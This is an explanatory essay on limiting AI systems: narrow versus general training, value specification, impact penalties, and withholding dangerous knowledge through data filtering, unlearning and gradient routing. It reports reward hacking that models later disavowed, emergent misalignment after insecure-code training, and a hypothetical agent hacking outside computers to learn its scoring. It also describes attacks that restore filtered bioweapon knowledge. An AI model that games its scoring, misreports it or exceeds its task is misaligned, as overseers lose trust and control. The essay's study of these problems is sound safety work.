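These cases don't explain why a general system would have an advantage at a narrow job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for an explanation in small neural networks, where they could control exactly what each network learned.

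The task used strings of 0s and 1s. In the main experiment, each string had 64 ordinary digits and four switches, each assigned its own set of four digits. When one switch was on, the network had to output whether that switch's set contained an odd or even number of 1s. When all four were on, it had to do the same for all sixteen digits together. The network was not given the assignment of digits to switches.

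The researchers trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within the first 200 million. The researchers also trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because a network that has found only some of the sixteen right digits, even fifteen of them, still does no better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen digits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose the four needed for each simple task. A network that has learned the four simple tasks can combine their answers. For instance, if three of the sets have odd totals and one has an even total, the overall total is odd.

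Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task faster than those with one, and somewhat more often (27 out of 40, compared with 19). This fits the explanation, because the second layer can combine answers the first has computed. But networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the simple tasks, so the explanation can't be complete.

The experiment supports the case for generality by showing a specific way that narrow training can fail. A company that trained an AI only on the job it wanted done might fail at that job, while a competitor that trained on a wider range of tasks succeeded. Michaud and colleagues admit, however, that the task is "fairly contrived" and that many narrow systems do learn from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to be trained on text from the internet.

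The extra tasks that helped were all components of the target skill. By analogy, an AI chemist might have to learn some physics and statistics before it could learn chemistry well, but that wouldn't be a reason to teach it salesmanship. The result supports making training as broad as the job requires, which may still be much narrower than training on everything on the internet.

### Can builders cut a general model down?

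If some skills need broad training, builders could train a general model first and then remove the skills they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this approach on networks trained in two skills, each of which combined its own set of simple tasks. They tried to keep one skill and remove the other.

They measured how much the network's error on the wanted skill changed when they removed each neuron, then deleted neurons starting with the least important. After some further training on the wanted skill, the network could often still do the unwanted one to some extent. Depending on the network's random starting point, the two skills could be separated cleanly or relied on many of the same neurons.

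A different kind of extra training worked better. The researchers trained the network on the wanted skill while charging it for every neuron it used, by minimising

L + λ × (sum of ‖w‖ over all neurons)

Here L is the error on the wanted skill, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a neuron's weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds a penalty of 5λ, and if it reduces the error by less than that, training tends to shrink its weights towards zero. After this training, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

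They then tried more realistic tasks. One was recognising handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Cutting down a large network that could recognise all ten digits took less data than training a small network from scratch or to copy the large one. It also produced smaller networks, since the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The other task was predicting Python code. The researchers removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, and retrained what was left on Python. For the same model size and amount of data, this method again worked better than starting from scratch or copying a larger model.

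Surprisingly, after enough retraining, a model that had lost randomly chosen parts did about as well as one that had lost the parts apparently least important for Python. This result is hard to explain if the model has separate neurons for Python, and it gives some support to Yudkowsky's warning about red cars and blue cars.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants small, efficient models. They are less informative about safety, because the researchers didn't check what the cut-down digit and Python models could still do outside their narrow tasks. A smaller model that predicts Python well might have forgotten everything else, or might relearn it quickly. (Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose is a related problem with its own methods.)

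### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies usually make a specialised language model by giving a general model extra training on one job. The result is still a general model, and the training can change how it behaves in situations unrelated to that job.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The model then sometimes behaved badly in ordinary conversation, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans or by giving harmful advice. On a selected set of questions about subjects other than programming, about 20% of its answers were like this, while the original model gave none. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

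The effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly sabotage its users, and applied this much more widely than the examples required.

Later work has looked for the cause inside the models. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature, linked to malicious characters in text, that strongly influenced the effect. They also restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the models' internal activity before and after the narrow training. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the unrelated test questions, which suggests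 that the training altered something the models use for both. They also tried different training schedules, but found none that taught the narrow task equally well and clearly reduced the harm elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. So the damage is broad but uneven, and it depends partly on what the model was like before that training.

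This evidence is about how a model tends to behave, whereas the argument for general cognition is about what it can do. GPT-4o could already write villainous speeches, and the training only made it more likely to do so unprompted. Still, anyone who hopes to get a limited AI by training a general one on a limited job would have to test it well outside that job. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation, so it doesn't have this problem.

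### Necessary, or just better funded?

General models could lead in a field because the work needs them, or because companies have spent much more on them. Companies have a good commercial reason to do so even if specialised systems would work equally well, because they can sell one general model to programmers, lawyers and students. They can sell a protein model only to people who work on proteins.

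Looking at which system currently holds the record can't separate these explanations. Three comparisons could help.

| Comparison | If the task needs a general model | If general models are only better funded |
|---|---|---|
| Give a specialised system equal computing power and engineering | It stops improving well short of the general model | It roughly catches up |
| Add unrelated material to the specialised system's training | It becomes much better at the task | It changes little |
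| Cut a general model down until it can do only the task | It becomes much worse at the task | It stays about as good |

The second comparison has to use material unrelated to the skill being taught. Michaud and colleagues added the components of the skill they were trying to teach, so their main experiment shows that a system needs a skill's prerequisites, but it doesn't show whether Roman history would help with mathematics. For the third comparison, they suggest that if a general model's ability is a large collection of separate procedures, builders should in principle be able to move the useful ones into a smaller system, but if it comes from a single algorithm that does everything, a narrow system might never be as strong.

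Nobody seems to have made these comparisons with models near the current frontier, and the first would be extremely expensive. AlphaProof's main training alone used the equivalent of 80,000 days on one AI chip, an amount Hubert and colleagues consider beyond the reach of most academic groups. A fair test in mathematics would have to continue developing AlphaProof's specialised approach with a budget similar to that of the general models that overtook it.

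AlphaProof also suggests that people may need general models to build narrow systems but not to run them, a possibility the table leaves out. Gemini wrote AlphaProof's practice problems, and a large network had to learn all ten digits before anyone could cut it down to five. If this is common, people could still deploy only narrow systems, and most users would never have access to anything more dangerous. But developers would first have to train the general model and keep it secure, so they would face the problem that limited AI was supposed to avoid.

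## Why a bounded task still involves complicated values

If developers had to train a general system but gave it only one modest job, they would still face value identification, Yudkowsky's second difficulty with limited AI. He describes it in *Value identification problem* as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". A single order seems to avoid most of this difficulty because it names the outcome. Arbital tests this idea with an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink.

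### Painting all the cars pink

The system first has to know what the finished job looks like. If someone holds a photograph of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this", the system receives only a grid of coloured dots. It might conclude that it should put more pink in front of the camera, or get the programmer to hold up more photographs. Putting the order into words would still leave open whether lorries, wrecks and museum pieces count as cars.

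The user also wants the system to *just* paint the cars pink. It must not paint everything on Earth pink in case some of it is a car, or use cheaper white paint and shine a pink light on it. It also must not build machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are painted, or build a second AI that does so.

The system must also avoid harming people nearby. It must not shoot somebody standing between the sprayer and the car, run anyone over, or choose a poisonous paint because it costs less. A human painter would know all this without being told, but none of it is in the order.

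Stopping is difficult too. If the user cancels the job halfway, switching off the AI may leave its painting machines running. If an owner repaints her car blue the next day, the right response depends on whether the order was to make the cars pink once or to keep them pink.

This list is long, but still shorter than a full account of what people value. Whoever gives the order has already decided that pink cars are a good idea, so the system doesn't have to.

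### Why the best plan is a strange one

A system that looks for the highest-scoring plan tends to find an extreme one that nobody intended, a problem known as edge instantiation. Gaps in its instructions would matter less if it chose an ordinary plan that satisfied the instructions.

*Edge instantiation* gives an early example, Bill Hibbard's suggestion to train AI on pictures of smiling people so that it would make people smile, in the hope that this would make them happy. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would instead fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because the goal rewards the number of smiles and ignores their size, and smaller faces leave room for more. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern. If a score depends on only some of the variables, optimising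 it will often push the others, which people may care about, to extreme values.

Forbidding each bad plan as it comes to mind doesn't help much, because the best remaining plan is also extreme. Suppose a system is filling a cauldron, and its builders try to prevent a flood by forbidding it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It could build small machines that weigh less than the limit and let them carry the water.

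Early tests may not reveal the problem either, because a weak system can't carry out extreme plans. A system that learned to produce smiles might tell jokes for years and look safe until it could manufacture smiling faces instead.

### The cauldron in numbers

The cauldron comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and it floods the workshop. MIRI treats the broom as an AI with this utility function:

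U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is not

The broom's goal is less safely bounded than it looks. The broom gains nothing by overfilling the cauldron, but it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because there might be a slow leak or its eyesight might be faulty. It therefore maximises its expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full.

Suppose this probability is 99.9% after four buckets. If the broom stops, its expected utility is 0.999. If it uses its spare time and materials to make more brooms that keep pouring, the probability might rise to 99.99%, and its expected utility to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but the utility function subtracts nothing for the water and wood used or the wet floors, so the broom keeps going. It can then look for a way to reach 99.999%.

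Mickey's own utility function would have more terms. MIRI's version includes −10 for a flooded workshop, +0.2 if the result is funny and −1,000,000 if someone dies. If these scores are added together, a gain of 0.0009 doesn't justify a one-in-10,000 chance of a flood or a one-in-a-billion chance of a death, because each risk lowers the expected score by 0.001.

Mickey can't list everything he cares about, so he might prefer one term that covers all of it. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2016, considers subtracting the system's impact, meaning how much else it changes:

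U = 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full, and 0 − Impact if it is not

The impact figures in this table are invented.

| Plan | Chance that the cauldron is full | Expected utility without the cost | Impact | Expected utility with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pour four buckets and stop | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.989 |
| Make more brooms and keep pouring | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.30 | 0.6999 |

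The broom now stops after four buckets, and the numbers can be quite rough. It would stop as long as the penalty for the extra brooms was at least 0.001 higher than the penalty for the four buckets, and the penalty for the four buckets was less than 0.999.

Arbital's *Low impact* describes the hope that a system can avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Measuring impact in a way that a clever system can't exploit is itself a hard problem. So is mild optimization, which means building a system that does the job well enough and then stops.

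A system with a modest overall goal can also have parts whose goals are not modest. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, requires that a task AGI's internal routines be bounded as well, with "nothing open-ended anywhere". For example, the part that proposes plans might also be trying to save disk space, and could propose "fill the room with water" because it takes up less space than "pour four buckets and shut down safely". If the rest of the system accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, it would accept the plan to flood the room.

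### Pointing at a strawberry

Instead of writing a formula, builders could teach the goal with examples. Suppose one person holds objects up to a webcam, and a second person, in a control room, presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. At least two goals fit these examples perfectly: finding strawberries, and finding whatever makes the second person press the button. A system that learned the second goal might study that person's psychology and find ways to get the button pressed without any strawberries.

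Researchers call this the "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" problem. More examples of the same kind won't solve it, because both goals fit all of them. One idea is to use the system's own model of how the lesson works. In that model, an object causes an image, a person sees the image, and her judgement causes a button press. The builders would require the goal to concern the object at the start of this chain and forbid any definition that depends on the person. They would first have to find how the model represents the object and the person, which may be difficult in a system that nobody designed by hand.

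A similar confusion can arise with no person involved. If every training photograph of a hidden tank shows a sunny day, and every photograph of an empty forest shows a cloudy day, a system may learn to recognise sunshine instead of tanks. Ideally, it would notice that both explanations fit the photographs and ask which one its users meant.

### Staying close to the examples

When examples fit several rules, a cautious system could choose a narrow one. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a guessing game. Somebody has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. All the rules in this table fit those answers.

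| Rule | Is it simple? | Other numbers it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | 1, 7, 9, 21 and infinitely many more |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Slightly less | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | None |

A system that prefers the simplest rule will choose the first, which allows −1 and enormous numbers that look nothing like the examples. The last rule only lists the examples, so it allows nothing new. A conservative concept is one of the two rules in between. It is simple enough to extend to new cases but covers as few of them as possible.

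In the practical version of the game, builders try to get an AI to make a safe burrito. If they show it five burritos and five other objects, the simplest rule that separates them probably won't involve poison. They could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as wrong, but the AI might still use ricin. If they add ricin, it might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the builders mostly need good examples. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a sixth that closely resembles them probably won't be either.

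The burritos themselves have to be similar, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical on camera. The method can also be similar. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because people normally make burritos that way, even if it knew how to assemble one from molecules. If an unusual step seemed much better, the system could flag it and ask. In the pink-car task, a plan to take stars apart for more paint would stand out immediately.

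A commenter asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. The reply was that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways their makers haven't noticed. For instance, a heavy penalty for accepting poisoned burritos has no effect if none of the examples is poisoned.

Conservatism can fail under a powerful search, because even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases, and a system that is maximising something else could select exactly those. Conservatism also works best for familiar tasks. There are plenty of burritos to copy, but nobody has built a device that uploads human brains or stops hostile superintelligences. A conservative planner would have to flag almost every step of such a project, and people would have to judge each one with little experience to guide them.

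### Predicting objections, or asking about large effects

Christiano and Yudkowsky's dispute over genies that ask for every order was partly about how well a system has to understand people before it can do a task safely. Christiano favoured "act-based agents", which work from the user's short-term preferences. According to a comment on Arbital, such an agent would treat "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user wants the cars painted but would object to poisonous paint and runaway machines. The agent then needs no separate theory of side effects, because people reject plans with terrible ones and the agent learns from this.

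Christiano doubted that any system could follow instructions safely without predicting its user roughly this well, because it would have to know what she would consider harmful. Yudkowsky thought a cautious system could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. His rule was that the system should avoid needless side effects and report large ones. A system that followed it would avoid some harmless actions and ask some unnecessary questions, but he considered that acceptable.

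They also disagreed about how dangerous wrong predictions are. Christiano argued that the catastrophe they both feared comes from a system skilfully pursuing an alien goal, whereas an agent that misjudges its user makes an ordinary error and does the wrong thing for a while. Developers could also train a classifier to catch any instruction that had even a 1% chance of making the user object vigorously. He saw one serious exception: an agent might suspect that it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user, and then predict bizarre instructions.

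Yudkowsky answered with an example of ten barrels that a person can see into but an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" for each. The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, which is reasonable given what it has observed but obviously wrong to anyone who can see the balls. Yudkowsky expected that some human judgements, like the one about the tenth barrel, would be impossible to work out from earlier ones.

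He also worried that small errors would build up. Suppose a user would raise an important objection about once per 100 rounds of orders. In any single round, the best guess is that she won't object, so an agent that always follows its best guess never takes the objection into account. It could instead choose its predicted replies at random, but then it has to get their frequencies right. Yudkowsky (2015) added that people may answer differently if they haven't lived through the 99 earlier exchanges that the system only simulated.

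The pink-car task shows where each approach is weak. Yudkowsky's rule should catch machines that never stop copying themselves, but it is worse at protecting a pedestrian. By most physical measures, one death is a tiny change, while repainting more than a billion cars, as the user asked, is a huge one. The system therefore needs some idea of what matters to people before it can decide which effects to report. Christiano's agent would easily protect the pedestrian, because anyone would object to running her over. It would have more trouble with plans whose danger the user wouldn't notice.

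In the discussion under *Low impact*, one participant said that developers don't need to list everything an AI must avoid, only to give it enough information to predict human judgements. Another participant agreed that no explicit list was needed but doubted that the training would work, because it would have to produce a concept that covers everything an AI shouldn't do, still permits a pivotal act, and stays accurate when a powerful search looks for edge cases.

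### Have language models solved this part?

Nobody could test how well a machine would predict people's objections across ordinary life until large language models made this possible. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that year, showed that value identification was easier than MIRI had claimed.

Barnett's point was that GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when people ask it whether an outcome is good or bad. This goes beyond understanding human values, since a system could understand them and still lie about them or say nothing. He thought GPT-4's judgement was approaching an average person's, and that developers would soon be able to use such a model as the missing utility function, including the terms for floods and deaths that Mickey left out. He did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail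 dramatically at filling a cauldron.

According to Barnett, people at MIRI replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Soares, for instance, had written that most of the problem lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

Barnett agreed that GPT-4 might not care, but he argued that MIRI had said it was hard both to specify the right goal and to get a system to pursue it. The talk about the broom supports him, since the first difficulty it lists is that the broom's utility function is missing terms. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. The timing matters because a model's judgement can help with safety only if it arrives before the dangerous abilities do.

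Whether average human judgement is good enough depends on how hard a system searches. Barnett thought that demanding better judgement was unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's early essays. Average human judgement may well be enough to check plans that a person might have written. But a learned utility function is still unreliable in unusual cases. If a powerful system searched through billions of plans for the one GPT-4 rated highest, it might find one whose description misled GPT-4. So Barnett's argument is most useful for systems that don't search very hard.

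A year later, Barnett said he had worded the essay carelessly but still held its main view. People had feared that AI would follow instructions too literally, but language models usually do what their users mean.

### Models that exceed their task

By then, developers were starting to give language models longer tasks and tools, which tests how reliably the models act on what they understand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models exploited faults in the scoring of its tasks instead of solving the problems. When METR asked the models about such cheating, they disavowed it.

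The same tendency would be more serious in a system with wider access. Suppose an AI agent taking a security test broke into an outside company's computers to learn how the test was scored. This would resemble the strawberry example, with the agent pursuing the button press instead of the fruit.

The cheating that METR found supports MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. The models rejected the same behaviour they had shown, so the cheating doesn't look like a misunderstanding of ordinary language. It is weaker support for the picture of the literal-minded broom, since a person might cheat on a test too. METR saw the cheating in tests, so it doesn't show how often a model would exceed its task in ordinary use.

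Barnett's argument also weakens one reason for choosing a bounded task. If a model can already judge outcomes across most of human life, its builders save less by having fewer values to convey. But a bounded task still gives them a boundary to test, so they can hold back a model that crosses it. How reliable the model needs to be depends on the task. A model that exceeds its scope once in every thousand tasks would do so about ten times a day at a company that gives it 10,000 tasks a day. People could probably repair most of the damage in ordinary office work, but if a system is powerful enough for a pivotal act, its first mistake might leave nobody able to repair the damage.

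## Withholding dangerous knowledge

If a system's first mistake could do irreparable damage, builders might prefer a system that doesn't know enough to make the worst mistakes. They would leave out one subject and let the system reason as well as it can about everything else. For example, a system that knew nothing about viruses would be little help to someone making a biological weapon, and a system that knew nothing about people would find it hard to deceive them. These limits could hold even if the system's goals turned out to be bad.

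### An AI that doesn't understand minds

The behaviourist genie is the most ambitious version of this idea. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes it as an AI that may use only approved, simplified models of minds. It might predict that a pedestrian will keep crossing the road, but not what would persuade her to reveal a password. The name comes from the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads.

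Arbital lists several dangers that withholding this knowledge might reduce. The most obvious is that the AI deceives or manipulates its programmers. The AI would also have more trouble improving itself, because it couldn't study its own mind closely. A very accurate model of a person might itself be conscious, so an AI that ran such models could cause suffering without anyone noticing. The strangest is that an AI might reason in detail about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and let their imagined threats influence it.

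According to Arbital, the genie could still perform some pivotal acts, such as uploading researchers, so it is one of the few candidates that might pass the double test. But its builders would still have to solve most of the other problems of a task AGI, including getting it to accept correction. They would also lose some of the best ways of telling it what they want. For instance, an AI that can't model the user can't use Christiano's method of predicting the user's objections.

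Arbital sketches two ways to build one. The AI could detect when any of its calculations is turning into a model of a mind, and switch to an approved model. This needs a test that has no loopholes, never passes a calculation that amounts to a person, and still passes enough harmless calculations for the AI to work. Alternatively, people could build the AI from known algorithms and approve each new subject before the AI starts on it. If the AI asked once per second to model people in some new way, its builders would have to check 86,400 requests a day by hand.

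In a comment on the page, Christiano said the idea wasn't worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought a fault like that would mean something was deeply wrong with the design, and he expected it to cause trouble some other way.

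### What's in the basement

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers the general problem of building an AI that learns about everything except one chosen thing. Its example is an AI that neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement, but is very good at predicting the rest of the world.

Withholding a fact from an AI is difficult because facts are connected. An AI that has to predict your electricity bill, the noises under the floor and your trips downstairs will do better if it takes the basement into account. If its builders forbid a model of the basement, it may construct something that does the same job without technically being one. Similarly, a mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime can't multiply 3 by 111. She also can't add up the digits of 333, because they sum to 9, and any number whose digits sum to 9 is divisible by 9.

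Yudkowsky thought a partial exclusion might be enough in practice. The AI can know some things about people, as long as it knows too little to manipulate anyone, and some resulting loss of accuracy in its other predictions is acceptable.

An exclusion also has to last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that exclusions are probably only "metastable", because a capable AI may have to undo one to do its job. If its builders had relied on the exclusion instead of preparing the AI to handle the subject safely, their work would be wasted. The essay gives only one scenario, but the problem seems likely to arise in any AI that can rewrite itself.

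### Inspecting work by an AI that can't predict its inspectors

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gave a better reason for keeping an AI ignorant of people, one that applies even if the AI isn't hostile. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system, and its designs look good when people test it on invented cities. If the AI knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. But if it has learned what people approve of, the designs may look good partly because they are good at winning approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

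Suppose an AI proposes 100 designs and 20 of them are good. Inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, so they approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, and about 69% of what they approve is good. Now suppose that the AI knows what inspectors like, and its bad designs pass 80% of the time. They approve 18 good designs and 64 bad ones, and the share falls to 22%. (The numbers are invented.)

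This partly answers Christiano's second objection. An AI trained to produce approved designs could mislead its inspectors even if nothing is deeply wrong with it, because good-looking designs are easier to find than good ones. Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem completely. Each time inspectors reject a strange design and adjust the AI, they also select for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was much weaker.

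They added that an AI's ignorance limits the harm from ordinary programming errors. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, an AI with a detailed account of human preferences might pursue whatever people most want to avoid. An AI that only solves puzzles would not have that information.

They also admitted that it is hard to find a good use for such an AI. People would have to turn every job into a precise specification that doesn't mention people, and such specifications usually leave out something important. Many jobs also reveal something about people. A transport system is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever designed it. Close supervision becomes harder too, because rewarding an AI for reasoning that people approve of gives it a motive to learn what they approve of.

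A related proposal called STEM AI would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its builders would inspect the network's internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. The system might cure diseases or design new materials, but it could still create a second AI that did model people. It also couldn't help much with alignment, which is largely about people. Its inventions might make powerful AI easier to build but no safer, unless its builders had it work on something that would help alignment researchers.

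### Learners that start almost empty

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to get capable specialists from an AI that nobody understands or trusts. He assumed that AI could already improve AI. People would then ask it for a smaller system instead of a smarter one:

smallest learner = Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest program that passes the tests)

The first AI rewrites the second. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, which here means the length of the program. The tests measure how well the new system performs after it has studied a set course of lessons. The system doesn't need to store anything it can learn from the lessons, so the shortest program will contain very little knowledge.

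Vocabulary, for example, would disappear because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. A baby can learn any human language but is born knowing the words of none. Most of history and biology would disappear for the same reason, and so would facts that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Detailed plans for acting in the world would also disappear, because they depend on facts that the tests don't require. What remained would mainly be something like mathematics and logic.

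People would then copy this learner and teach each copy a single speciality from material they had checked. They could shrink the specialist again until it could no longer learn. As in the later plan for AI services, they could also restart it before every job and combine it with other specialists. In Drexler's engineering example, one component talks to the user and another turns the request into a physical specification. The components that design and test the product receive only the specification, so the components with the strongest engineering ability never interact with a person.

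Drexler acknowledged that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" what an AI could infer from everyday facts about the world. Another, more practical obstacle is that an untrained neural network contains almost no knowledge but learns very slowly. Today's language models learn new tasks quickly only because they have first trained on an enormous amount of text, which also gives them the knowledge he wanted to leave out.

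A different proposal withholds only the system's knowledge of itself. Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) describes an oracle that learns to predict all the data on the internet but has no concept of "me". It might know from the news that a computer in Mexico is running an AI project without concluding that it is that AI. Byrnes thought such a system could not plan to manipulate people or preserve itself, because it wouldn't know that it existed or that its answers had effects.

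Users couldn't ask it questions in the usual way, since it wouldn't know that anyone was talking to it. They would have it calculate the most likely future in which, for example, somebody cures cancer within ten years, and then they would copy the cure. To stop it from predicting its own answers, they could specify a future in which the discoverers had no AI oracle. The description might omit an important detail, such as the cure also starting a plague, so users would ask follow-up questions about the cure's effects.

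Commenters mostly accepted that such an oracle would be safe but doubted that anyone could build one. One pointed out that an AI can often predict the world better if it knows it is part of that world, so training may well produce self-knowledge. Another noted that evolution has no concept of itself either, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes accepted some of the criticism and corrected two of his examples after deciding they might be self-aware.

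### Filtering the training data

When developers withhold knowledge in practice, they choose much narrower subjects and mostly aim to stop people from misusing the AI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

The researchers first searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small language model could then classify the rest as safe to keep or not. This screening used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set.

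O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with a public set of questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models trained on filtered data had to assess each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

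The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, which took around 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models largely resisted this, whereas methods that developers apply after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues thought attackers might be held back more by a shortage of good training material. The question set and its documents had cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to get.

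Filtering whole documents misses small fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from English pages that quoted a few French phrases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. If a novelist's biography mentions the disease that killed him, a document filter must keep or delete the whole biography, while a token filter can hide just the name of the disease. Rathi and Radford either replaced the filtered tokens with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

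They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering made answers to ordinary health questions a tenth as likely to be correct. The researchers found no noticeable loss in other subjects.

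Rathi and Radford tested relearning directly and found filtering about ten times as robust as a leading method of removing knowledge after training. The figure of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing to restore the knowledge.

Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that a model can't refuse dangerous requests if it doesn't recognise them.

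### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering doesn't help a developer who has already trained the model. Unlearning methods try to remove a subject from a finished model by training it further. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity when it processes text about the unwanted subject, so that it can't interpret the text. The training is meant to leave activity on other subjects unchanged.

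O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when the model was asked ordinary questions, and better in some multiple-choice tests. But its effect soon wore off when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. Those articles couldn't have taught the model the dangerous biology, so it must still have had that knowledge. The table compares the two methods under different attacks.

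| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on unrelated text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Train the model on the missing subject | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Give the model a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Train it on the subject and give it the passage | Fails | Fails |

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspected that even false biology made the models more familiar with the topic and better at guessing.

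### Confining a subject to removable parts

Developers can also let the model learn the subject but control where in the network the knowledge is stored. Each training example slightly adjusts a network's parameters. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers choose which parameters each kind of example can adjust. If examples about viruses can change only one part of the network, most of what it learns about viruses should end up there, and the developers can later delete that part.

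The method can work with imperfect labels, because once part of the network specialises in viruses, it may also learn from examples about viruses that nobody labelled. But the original version made training much less efficient. When *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the fully trained model was only about as good as one that used a lenient data filter had been after 20% of its training. A newer version called SGTM kept more general knowledge for the same loss of biology.

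*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses the idea to turn one model into several products. The model has a core for general knowledge and a small module for each sensitive subject. A developer could switch on the virology module for approved scientists and leave it off for everyone else. The developer can also let training on a sensitive subject change the core, which makes the model better at that subject but leaves more of the knowledge behind when the module is off. Unlike filtering, this method teaches the model the dangerous knowledge, so a thief who stole the complete model would get every module.

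*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to bad behaviour that a model picks up during reinforcement learning. It adds removable parts to an already trained model instead of training a new one. The models had 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues' earlier reinforcement learning test used a network of 273,000 parameters in a world of 25 squares.

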